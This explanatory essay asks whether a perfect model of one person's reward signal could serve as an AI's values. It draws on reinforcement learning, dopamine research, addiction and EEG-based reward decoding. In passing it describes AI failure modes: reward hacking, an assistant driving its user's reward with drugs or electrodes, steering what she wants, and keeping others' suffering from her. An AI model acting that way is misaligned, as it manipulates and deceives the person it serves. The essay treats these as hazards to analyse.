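# Whether a perfect model of one person's reward signal is a valid target for an AI's values

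## The proposal and the argument for it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue. One proposal takes the aim from a single person's brain. Suppose an AI assistant works for a woman named Ana, planning her evenings, answering her mail and spending some of her money. It can calculate a number for exactly how rewarding any outcome it could bring about would be for her, and it never mistakes her politeness for pleasure. Its developers have instructed it to make that number as large as possible over the rest of her life. Whether this objective is sound depends a good deal on what "rewarding" means. The word gets its exact meaning from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from a score.

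### Reward, return and value

A reinforcement learner, or agent, is always in some *state*, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. When it takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the *reward signal*. The *reward function* is the rule that turns a situation, or the agent's perception of it, into that number. Nobody shows the agent the right action. A chess program, for example, may get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and it has to learn how to play from those numbers. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state.

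An action can pay off long after the agent takes it, so the agent does not go after the next reward alone. It tries to maximize the *discounted return*:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that determines the weight given to later rewards.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the learner is Ana's brain. On Monday evening she can stay in and watch television, or go to the first rehearsal of a choir where she knows nobody. Over three weeks, television would bring her rewards of 4, 1 and 1, and the choir would bring −1, 3 and 6. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per week, the return from television is 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.71. The return from the choir is −1 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 6 = 6.56, which is higher despite the unpleasant first night.

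A *value function* is a learner's own estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. After the first rehearsal, Ana's situation has a value of 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4. The value of setting out on Monday is then −1 + 0.9 × 8.4, which is 6.56 again. Many learning programs use this shortcut to build up their estimates step by step, adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the situation that follows. Reward and value can differ greatly, as in the first rehearsal, which has a bad reward but a good value. Because a value is a prediction, it can also be wrong in a way that a reward cannot.

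If γ is 0.5 instead, the television scores 4.75 and the choir 2, although Ana's rewards haven't changed. (The two tie at a γ of about 0.82.) So a developer with a complete record of how rewarding each moment would be still has to decide how to add the moments up. The developer could copy whatever discounting Ana's brain uses, but that isn't obviously a good choice. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) counts severe discounting of the future among the reasons people prefer things that harm them.

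The proposal involves two agents that are easy to confuse. Ana's brain has a reward function, which trains Ana. The assistant has an objective, and its developers choose to copy Ana's reward signal into it. This does not give the assistant hunger or a liking for company. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes related research on how to give an AI prosocial drives of its own, modeled on human ones. Such an AI would resemble Ana, whereas the assistant in the proposal aims to satisfy her.

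### What an AI could be aligned with

An *alignment target* is what designers want an AI's objective to match. Several things about one person could serve as the target, and they conflict. Suppose, for example, that Ana smokes but has wished for years that she didn't.

Her choices are the easiest to observe. She buys a pack a day, so an assistant that matched her choices would keep supplying her with cigarettes. Besides self-harm, Gabriel objects that people have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and that people who have had little learn to want less. Choices can even fail to show what a person wants at the time. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, though they understand the rule,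 and get two. An observer who inferred their preferences from that choice would wrongly conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

The assistant could look deeper and try to serve Ana's desires. But she wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it, and the assistant can't tell from a list of her desires which of the two it should serve.

That leads many people to favor her *considered values*, meaning what she would endorse caring about after informed reflection. In the smoking case, she would presumably endorse quitting. Gabriel discusses a similar idea, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, and raises David Hume's objection that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end, including a cruel one.

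Ana's *welfare*, or how well her life goes for her, differs from what she would endorse on reflection, because a person can reflectively endorse a sacrifice that leaves her worse off. An assistant that served Ana's welfare would not help her ruin her lungs, but it might help her steal if stealing were in her interest. This is one reason Gabriel prefers moral principles to any of these targets.

The remaining candidate is reward. *AI alignment and human reward* (Butlin, 2021) starts from the observation that people value things in several ways at once, so "learn what humans value" doesn't specify what an AI should learn. If people engage in reinforcement learning, one of these ways is by having a reward function. Ana's probably assigns some reward to each cigarette and a good deal of negative reward to the illness that may follow. The total depends on the discount factor γ, among other things.

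### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for reward as the target runs as follows.

1. A person has a single reward signal.
2. A model can capture it perfectly.
3. What scores high on it is good for the person, or is what the person values.
4. An AI that has the model as its objective will pursue those things in a way the person would accept.
5. One person's signal is enough.

If all five premises hold, a perfect model of one person's reward signal is a valid alignment target. Each premise can be false even if the others are true, and the evidence for them comes from quite different sources.

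Premise 1 is partly a question for neuroscience, but it also rests on assumptions that are easy to miss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that aligning an AI with "human rewards" treats a person's preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and other people. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Giving each outcome a single number forces preferences to be complete, because any two numbers can be compared. Ana, however, may neither prefer her career to an old friendship, nor the reverse, nor be exactly indifferent between them.

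"Perfectly" in premise 2 means that the model gives Ana's true reward signal in every situation the AI could bring about. A capable AI could bring about situations that no human has ever been in, so a model that was right about every day of her life so far could still be wrong about those.

Premise 3 joins two claims with "or". High reward might be good for Ana without being what she values, or the reverse, so support for one claim is not support for the other. Butlin finds reasons for both optimism and pessimism about the first claim. On the second, Sotala offers the rival view that human values are concepts that summarize situations in which a person has been rewarded before, and that the person has come to value for their own sake. On this view, Ana's values are in something like her value function, and even a perfect model of her reward signal would be a model of what produced them.

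Premise 4 is that the AI will actually pursue what the model scores highly, by means Ana could accept. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) directly asks whether developers should consider only the user's goals and well-being or other people's too. Premise 5 is that they should consider only the user's.

### Why the idea attracts people

Part of the appeal is that the signal looks measurable. Reward is supposed to be a quantity that a brain computes and that leaves traces, whereas considered values are hypothetical and philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Researchers have tried to use the outward traces for some time. *Magical Categories* quotes Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines learn to recognize human happiness and take it as their reinforcement. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) used facial expressions to train a user interface by reinforcement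 learning, because explicit feedback requires effort from the user. More recently, David Silver and Richard Sutton have suggested that "grounded signals" from the world can supply an AI's rewards, in a paper that *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes.

A smile is only evidence about reward, and looking inside the brain helps less than one might hope. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a complete human utility function from data, points out that anyone who looks there still has to know how to interpret what they find. Somebody must decide which activity counts as the reward signal, because a recording of the brain does not identify it.

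The proposal also avoids the need to write down human values, which AI developers have a poor record of doing. Gabriel describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained to maximize its score went around in circles collecting points and never finished the race. This is *reward hacking*, scoring high on a reward function in a way its designer did not intend. The lesson in the essay on ambitious value learning is that even small errors in a written objective can lead to bad results, and that learning the objective from data may work better than thinking hard about how to write it. Using a person's reward signal seems better still, because evolution has already produced the function and the developer only has to copy it.

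The proposal's most interesting attraction, at least to philosophers, is that reward seems to underlie everything else a person wants. In Butlin's account, a person's reward function is an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purposes of learning. It assigns positive values to food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and negative values to injury and illness. It does not include ice cream, books, sports or particular friendships, because people have to learn to value these and might have learned to value other things with a different upbringing. In that sense, the reward function holds a person's most fundamental values.

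Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, following the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, describes where reward signals might arise in the brain. A mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem sends the signals that train a "learning subsystem", which includes the neocortex. The details are far from validated, and Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of such signals, which fits poorly with premise 1. But the account does give learned preferences an innate basis.

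The reason to look beneath learned preferences is that they mix up ends and means. Ana may want money only for what it buys, but an AI that studied her behavior could easily record money as one of her goals and accumulate more than she had any use for. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often have this flaw, expressing people's beliefs about how to reach their goals along with the goals themselves. A signal that existed before those beliefs seems to avoid the problem. How much it helps depends on whether the signal already contains the ends Ana cares about, or whether she acquired some of them along with the means.

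### What perfection removes and what it leaves

Assuming a perfect model is a useful thought experiment because it rules out a whole class of failures. The assistant cannot misread Ana. It avoids the standard problem with inferring goals from behavior, which is that many different reward functions would explain the same actions equally well. Its model also does not break down in unfamiliar circumstances. *What is ambitious value learning?* similarly assumes unlimited computing power and data, including data from people in simulated worlds with false memories, to ask whether the target would be right even then.

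Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, distinguish a true reward function, which expresses what the designer prefers among outcomes, from the proxy that the AI maximizes. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI that maximizes a proxy produces catastrophe, unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about the true function. Under the same conditions, random behavior is safe. They illustrate this with a humanoid robot. With an untrained network in control, it falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal.

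A perfect model makes the proxy and the true reward function identical, and so escapes the theorem, only if premise 3 holds. In the theorem, "true reward function" means what the designer prefers, while the perfect model is a model of something in Ana's brain. If premise 3 fails, Ana's reward signal is itself the proxy, and the developers have an exact copy of the wrong thing.

Even if premise 3 holds for the life Ana leads now, some failures remain possible. In textbook reinforcement learning, reward is computed outside the agent, where the agent can't change the computation at will. For the assistant, reward is computed in Ana's head, which the assistant can act on. If a drug or an electrode would drive her signal higher than any choir could, a perfect model will predict that. The model's accuracy doesn't prevent the problem and may make it worse. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI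 desires* describes the general pattern, in which an AI's motivations come to fit a reward function too well and the AI exploits the function's edge cases, for instance by forcing people to give positive feedback.

In a gentler version, the AI changes what Ana wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI whose reward depends on the user's current instructions and is summed over time. Such an AI has an incentive to talk the user into instructions that are easier to satisfy. An assistant that can influence what Ana finds rewarding likewise has an incentive to steer her toward things that are easier to provide.

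Developers would also have to get the AI to act on the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two ways training by reward can go wrong: goal misspecification, where the objective itself is mistaken, and *goal misgeneralization*, where the AI learns a goal that agrees with the reward function in training but departs from it in new situations. A perfect model of Ana could help only with the first. If developers use the model to train a neural network, the network will have whatever goal the training produced. They could avoid this by building a planner that consults the model directly before each action, but that would not solve the problems of the drug and the electrode.

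Improving the model does not make the assistant value other people for their own sake. They matter to it only as far as what happens to them affects Ana's signal. A neighbor whose troubles she never hears about does not matter at all, and the assistant could reduce the effect of a neighbor's suffering on her signal by making sure she does not find out.

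## Whether a person has a single reward signal

Anyone recording Ana's reward signal would have to choose which quantity to record, because neuroscientists use "reward" for at least four. Suppose she smells fresh pastries on her way to work, goes into the bakery and eats one. The sweetness is a *primary reward*, meaning her brain treats it as good without having learned to. The *reward prediction error* is the reward she gets minus the reward she expected. *Wanting* is the motivation that draws her into the bakery, and *liking* is the pleasure of the taste.

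The four usually rise and fall together, so it hardly matters which one a researcher means. The choice matters a great deal when an AI maximizes one of them, because the AI would look for situations in which that one is as high as possible, and the other three may be low there.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best-known candidate is dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release and that many people think of as the brain's pleasure signal. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace a different account to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague. In recordings from monkeys, 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons fired faster when an unexpected reward arrived and slowed down when an expected one failed to arrive. They did not change their firing at all for a reward that the monkey fully expected. That is how the error behaves in temporal-difference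 learning, the step-by-step method from the choir example:

δ = r + γV(after) − V(before)

Here δ (delta) is the prediction error, r is the reward just received, and V(before) and V(after) are the values of the situation the learner just left and the one it just entered.

Suppose the pastry gives Ana a reward of 10, γ is 0.9 per step, and nothing of interest follows the pastry, so V(after) is 0. On her first visit the smell has a value of 0, so when she eats the pastry the error is 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10. Her brain then raises the smell's value by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is a half, the smell has a value of 5 on her second visit, and the same pastry produces an error of 10 − 5 = 5. After many visits the smell has a value of 10 and the error is 10 − 10 = 0, but the pastry's reward is still 10.

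The error now occurs earlier, at the smell. If the smell reaches Ana unexpectedly, when the value is 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (2005) describes the same shift in recordings, where the burst of activity moves with training from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it. If the bakery has sold out, the error is −10 and the neurons pause firing. As *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (2010) points out, firing cannot fall below zero, so the neurons can't register the full size of a disappointment as easily as that of a pleasant surprise.

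Real neurons don't fit the formula exactly. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* (2016) mentions an experiment in which 12% of the neurons still responded to fully predicted rewards, so it is safer to call the response "near zero" than "zero". But there is good causal evidence that dopamine can act as an error signal. A rat that already knows one cue predicts food will normally learn nothing about a second cue presented with it, since the food is no surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 experiment in which researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

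This makes the prediction error a poor quantity to maximize. If Ana's expectations are accurate, her errors average zero whether her life is good or bad. An assistant that maximized the sum of her errors would benefit whenever she forgot a pleasure she had come to expect, because it could then surprise her again.

Recent findings also make it harder to speak of a single dopamine signal. In *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026) made the first measurements of fast dopamine changes in healthy people, recording from the nose. As the participants learned, the dopamine peaks moved from the reward to the cue, whether the reward was a drink or money. That supports the classical account, although how closely dopamine in the nose tracks dopamine in the midbrain is a separate question.

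Other results don't fit this account. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues with no reward attached. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) identifies a second error signal in mice, in the tail of the striatum (a deep structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine). This signal concerns movements and helps the animal repeat what it has done before, regardless of value. Dopamine also affects how animals move from second to second, so *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) treats it as an open problem whether a given burst makes an animal learn, move or do both. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference account significantly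 or to abandon it. A developer who read off Ana's dopamine would therefore record a mixture of signals, some of them unrelated to reward.

### Wanting without liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge at first shared the view that dopamine causes pleasure. Experiments on rats' facial expressions changed his mind. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, so an experimenter can estimate how much they like a taste without relying on whether they seek it out. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes what happened when researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. But when researchers put sugar solution directly into their mouths, they licked their lips as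 much as normal rats did. They could even learn to dislike a sweet taste that had made them ill. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat more, but they liked the food no better.

Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018), he distinguishes this from everyday desire, such as Ana's desire to quit smoking. This wanting attaches to cues, comes in bursts and can be unconscious. For example, Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

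In the most extreme example of this separation, rats wanted something painful. Experimenters activated a rat's amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever the rat came across a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Normal rats avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

Wanting and liking separate less cleanly in humans. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 131 volunteers took a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo, then squeezed a handgrip to earn chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm. Average effort for the milk was 80.2 on placebo, 75.0 on the dopamine blocker and 73.5 on the opioid blocker. Only the opioid blocker weakened the link between liking a reward and smiling at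 it. That result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, although a second statistical method supported it. These findings are roughly what Berridge's account predicts, since it gives opioids a role in both wanting and liking. But neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards.

*Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour* (Osugo, Wall and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer course of the same dopamine blocker, giving it to healthy volunteers for seven days. Total scores rose on a scale that covers loss of motivation, pleasure and emotional expression, but the clear changes were in expression and speech. Neither loss of pleasure nor loss of motivation increased significantly. With 25 volunteers, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it doesn't show dopamine blockade removing motivation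 while sparing pleasure, as the rat experiments did.

For Ana, the distinction matters most in addiction. According to the incentive-sensitization theory, which Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993, repeated bouts of drug use make a vulnerable person's dopamine system over-responsive to the drug and its cues. This change increases wanting without increasing liking, and it can last for years after the person stops. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed an alcohol problem wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and roughly constant. Rival theories attribute addiction more to withdrawal, habit or weakened self-control, and some prominent addiction researchers still hold that a loss of dopamine function dulls pleasure. But if people took drugs only for pleasure or to escape withdrawal, it would be hard to explain why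 they relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

Treatment for Parkinson's disease comes closer to an experiment on human wanting. Neurologists often treat the disease's movement symptoms with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports such problems in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them, in a cohort in Luxembourg. Nobody assigned the patients to treatment at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. However, *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) reports that the symptoms depend on the dose and often recede when doctors reduce or stop the drug, which makes them hard to attribute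 to the patients' personalities.

Estimates of how common this is vary widely. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 17% from a large cohort, and a longitudinal study in which over half of patients on agonists had the problem at least once within five years. Robinson and Berridge say up to 45% of patients may experience strong new urges. The estimates differ partly because some cover only patients who have the problem when surveyed while others include anyone who has ever had it, and partly because patients often don't tell their doctors about it.

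The urges can be oddly specific. *True vignettes* (Friedman, Akbar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases that doctors wrote down from memory, describes a woman on an agonist who became fascinated by vacuum cleaners. She bought one, then a second to avoid carrying the first upstairs, then one for her son and a small handheld one, and she kept checking the vacuum cleaners whenever she visited a department store. She herself found the interest bizarre. An assistant that took her wanting as its objective would have kept supplying her with vacuum cleaners.

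### Where the reward comes from

The prediction-error formula needs a reward r as an input. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes says the brain's steering subsystem supplies it. This subsystem runs on rules that the genome specifies, whereas the learning subsystem learns from scratch. The learning subsystem also includes the striatum and cerebellum, and Byrnes estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the brain. Some of the steering subsystem's rules control the body directly, such as the one that gives a cold person goosebumps. Others produce the training signals. For example, one rule makes getting food more rewarding when the body is short of it.

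The genome can specify a detector for sweetness, but not for debt, popularity or a wrong note in a choir rehearsal, because the brain has to learn those concepts and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Yet Ana would find singing a wrong note on her own in front of the choir very unpleasant. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. Asterisk explains that, after enough experience, such a circuit can connect a learned idea to an innate reaction, so the steering subsystem can react to "everyone heard that" without any concept of a choir.

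If this is right, Ana's primary rewards are innate in origin but depend heavily on what she has learned. Songbirds offer some support. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each note it sings matches the memory. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So the bird's standard for a good note is learned and applies only in some settings. A perfect model of Ana's reward would likewise have to include a large part of what she knows.

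In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) use anatomy to argue for a similar division. Recent atlases of the mouse brain show that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. They think this is because a learning system can grow by adding copies of the same parts, while each innate drive needs its own parts. They call the steering subsystem a high-dimensional reward function. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in it can produce thirst, itching, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation.

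The variety of cells is weaker evidence for a reward function than for innate machinery in general. Chen and Macosko emphasize how much circuitry it takes to swallow without choking, and none of that circuitry has to produce reward. They also note that puberty and body fat change the relative strength of innate drives, so even if Ana's brain contains a reward function, that function changes over her life.

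### One number or many

"High-dimensional" can describe a function's inputs or its outputs. Premise 1 is true if the function takes in hundreds of facts about Ana's body and surroundings and produces a single number, but not if it produces hundreds of numbers. Chen and Macosko lean toward the single-number reading when they describe the steering subsystem as an arbiter that converts competing pressures into "the immediate neural currency of pleasure, pain and drive", but that description lists three quantities. Byrnes's account has hundreds of training signals, but it fits the premise better than that number suggests. One is a main reward signal, which reaches only part of the learning subsystem, and most of the others train more specific predictions, such as whether goosebumps are coming.

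Rolls (2025) estimates in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that humans have about 100 primary rewards and punishers, each with its own genes and its own feeling. Whether these amount to one signal depends on whether the brain adds them up. Suppose lunch gives Ana 6 invented units of food reward and 1 of company, and a walk with a friend gives 0 and 5. If she is hungry and her brain weights the two kinds equally, lunch totals 7 and the walk 5. If she has just had a large breakfast and food counts for only a fifth as much, lunch totals 2.2 and the walk still totals 5. A brain that performs this sum somewhere has a single reward signal. If no part of the brain performs it, and different rewards train different circuits, the AI's developers would have to choose the weights themselves, and the total would reflect their judgment about Ana rather than a measurement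 of her.

The evidence on this is mixed. Many neuroscientists expect the brain to value different rewards in a common currency, since people can choose between lunch and a walk. Korb and colleagues expected their drugs to affect milk and stroking in the same way, but effort fell only for the milk. Dudhabhate and Costa report that several groups now explain the variety among dopamine neurons by proposing that the neurons carry several value functions in parallel. The brain could still sum these values at some later stage, but choosing doesn't require a sum. Ana could choose the walk because one circuit happened to win a competition at that moment, without her brain representing how good the walk was overall.

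Nathaniel Daw, John O'Doherty and others have developed a related view, that the brain has several systems for learning value. In the version Rolls describes, an animal under goal-directed control stops working for a food as soon as it has eaten its fill of it, but carries on if the action has become a habit. Reasoning can also lead to action, and its goals can differ from those of the emotional systems. So Ana might light a cigarette after coffee out of habit, go out to buy another pack because of a craving, and throw the pack away because she has thought about it. This does not refute premise 1, since several systems could all learn from one reward, but it does make her behavior a poor guide to what that reward is.

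Some doubt that the brain has a reward function at all. Brain recordings don't label the reward signal, and if these doubts are right, there may be no such signal to label. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield have defended an alternative in which animals track how far they are from various desired states, such as being fed or warm, and try to reduce the distance. On this view, food is good for Ana only to the extent that she lacks it, and the notion of reward adds little. The best reply is that something in the brain must mark some outcomes as better than others, or animals could not learn what to repeat, and that this is all a reward function has to do. That seems right, but it establishes only that there is feedback of some kind, and premise 1 needs a single quantity that a model could copy.

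The doubt is hard to settle because what counts as the reward depends on where a theorist draws the line between agent and environment. Andrew Barto, who introduced temporal-difference learning with Richard Sutton, has pointed out that textbook diagrams show the reward coming from the environment, but when Ana eats a pastry, her own nervous system computes the reward from what is on her tongue and how hungry she is. The "agent" in the diagram must therefore be smaller than Ana, with the rest of her brain and body counting as its environment. If the boundary is drawn around the learning subsystem, the reward is whatever comes in from the hypothalamus and brainstem. If it is drawn around the striatum, dopamine looks like the incoming signal. And if Thought Assessors exist, no boundary fully separates the learning subsystem from the source of its reward, because the subsystem helps to compute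 that reward. All of these can be good descriptions of the same brain, but they give an AI different things to maximize.

### What each choice would commit the proposal to

The prediction error can be ruled out, because it would be about zero for a person who has a wonderful life and knows it. The other three quantities remain possible, though two of them would make this a different proposal.

Wanting is probably the easiest to measure, because it shows in effort, attention and approach. But if the developers made it the target, they would have to treat a craving as something to increase. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette on a long flight until it is nearly over, presumably because they know they can't have one. An assistant that maximized wanting would therefore have a reason to leave cigarettes where Ana can see them, while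 a sensible friend would use the same observation to help her quit.

Liking avoids this, and it is a somewhat plausible thing to care about. Choosing it would turn the proposal into a form of hedonism, the view that pleasure is what makes a life go well. It would also lose the connection to learning that made reward seem fundamental, since the rats without dopamine still liked sugar but did nothing to get it. The developers would also need a way to measure liking, and in the experiment by Korb and colleagues, the opioid blocker changed people's facial expressions but not their ratings.

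That leaves primary reward, which is closest to the meaning of "reward" in reinforcement learning and to the innate dispositions that Butlin described. It is also the hardest of the four to observe. A developer who chose it would be committed to the weights that Ana's brain gives to food, company, status and everything else, and to how hunger and age change them. The developer would also be assuming that her brain combines these into one number, which neither the dopamine recordings nor the cell atlases has established.

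## What a perfect model would need, and how human signals are misread

Premise 2 covers every situation the assistant could bring about, but researchers can check a model only against situations that have already occurred. This gap matters because an assistant that searches for the highest reward has a reason to consider plans unlike anything in Ana's past.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

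Suppose the assistant can choose among 1,000 evenings for Ana. Its model predicts the exact reward for 999 of them, and the best of those has a reward of 10. On the remaining evening she takes an untried mixture of sedatives. The true reward for that evening would be −50, but the model predicts 30. The model's average error is only 0.08 (80 ÷ 1,000), but the assistant picks the evening with the highest predicted reward, so it always picks the sedatives. If the other 999 evenings are like ones she has already had, testing the model against her past will find no error.

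A cruder model might be wrong by 2 on every evening, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its average error is 25 times larger, but the assistant does much better with it. The model estimates at least 8 for the best evening, so the evening the assistant picks also has an estimate of at least 8, and its true reward is at least 6. Ana can therefore lose at most 4.

One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about training AI on people's ratings, says an approximate model is fine if it is approximately right everywhere. The exception is outcomes that are very bad and that the model also rates as very bad, where larger errors are acceptable. If the model had rated the sedatives at −130, its error would have been just as large but harmless, because the assistant would never choose them.

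The other participant wonders whether a trillion varied examples of happy situations might be enough data to leave no important way for an AI's concept of happiness to go wrong. The same participant describes a failure in which an AI fills the world with people who go through the motions of having fun but aren't conscious. This seems hard to rule out with examples, since everyone in them was conscious. More data helps only if it varies in every respect that matters, and a capable AI can create variations that nobody thought of.

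The safest way to model Ana's reward signal correctly in every situation would be to copy the mechanism that produces it, instead of fitting a curve to past signals. Researchers would first have to observe that mechanism.

### Reading the signal from the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people see something go wrong, their EEG shows a characteristic, involuntary response called the *error-related potential*. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to carry a can past obstacles. A neural network, the decoder, used the EEG to estimate the probability p that the person had seen an error. The training added a weighted reward of 1 − p to the arm's rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

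The decoder for each of the twelve people learned from the other eleven, and most decoders were 70 to 90% accurate. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time. It never succeeded with only the success and collision rewards, and it succeeded 54% of the time with a detailed reward that the researchers designed by hand.

However, the twelve people never saw this arm. The researchers trained it by replaying EEG from a public dataset, recorded while the twelve watched a robot in an earlier experiment. The result is good evidence that a noisy error signal can help a robot learn, but it doesn't show that anyone approved of what this robot learned to do.

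Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same dataset for a similar task and varied the weight of the brain signal, α (alpha). The reward at each step was:

r = r(task) + α(0.5 − p)

If the decoder gives a 90% probability of an error and α is 0.3, the arm loses 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the decoder gives a 50% probability, the adjustment is zero.

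| Weight α | Success rate | Spread | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 | ±0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | ±0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | ±0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | ±0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | ±0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | ±0.32 | 1.86 |

Every spread is larger than its success rate. For a rate of 0.37, a spread of 0.45 is close to the largest possible, so the arm probably tended to either succeed or fail nearly every time. The exact ranking of the weights is therefore uncertain. The general benefit has better support. With α at 0.3, the researchers trained the arm five times with each person's decoder, and with nearly every person's decoder it learned faster than with the task reward alone.

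They attribute the drop at 0.5 to amplified noise and excessive caution, and the arm did have the fewest collisions at that weight. The formula may also contribute, because with α at 0.5, an arm that never appears to make a mistake earns up to 0.25 at every step, whether or not it finishes the task. But in the experiment by Kim, Shin and Lee, the highest weight they tried, 0.7, worked best, so a developer can't simply look up how much weight to give the signal.

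Error-related potentials respond to errors the observer didn't expect, so they resemble the prediction error more than primary reward. Someone who has come to expect a clumsy robot might stop reacting to its clumsiness.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what people like. Ten people looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted their answers with 81% accuracy from EEG recorded before the button press. Whenever the decoder detected dissatisfaction, an AI rewrote the prompt and the image generator tried again. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts, since the 65% was for the first image. The researchers also discarded trials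 in which people changed their answer when asked again, so the results don't cover ambivalence like Ana's about smoking.

EEG shows a reaction only after the event, but an assistant that plans needs to know the reaction in advance. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) describes a network trained to predict the EEG response from an image of the road, and uses the prediction as part of a self-driving program's reward. This is a small version of what premise 2 requires, and it has the same weakness as the example of the 1,000 evenings, because the network's predictions are guesses when a scene is unlike any in its data.

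Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow in the prefrontal cortex, with a delay of five to seven seconds. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that would draw on "the intrinsic human reward system". *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the experiment, in which 25 people watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander or the game Flappy Bird. The programs that people watched sometimes switched to playing badly, and decoders learned to tell good play from bad using the blood-flow data.

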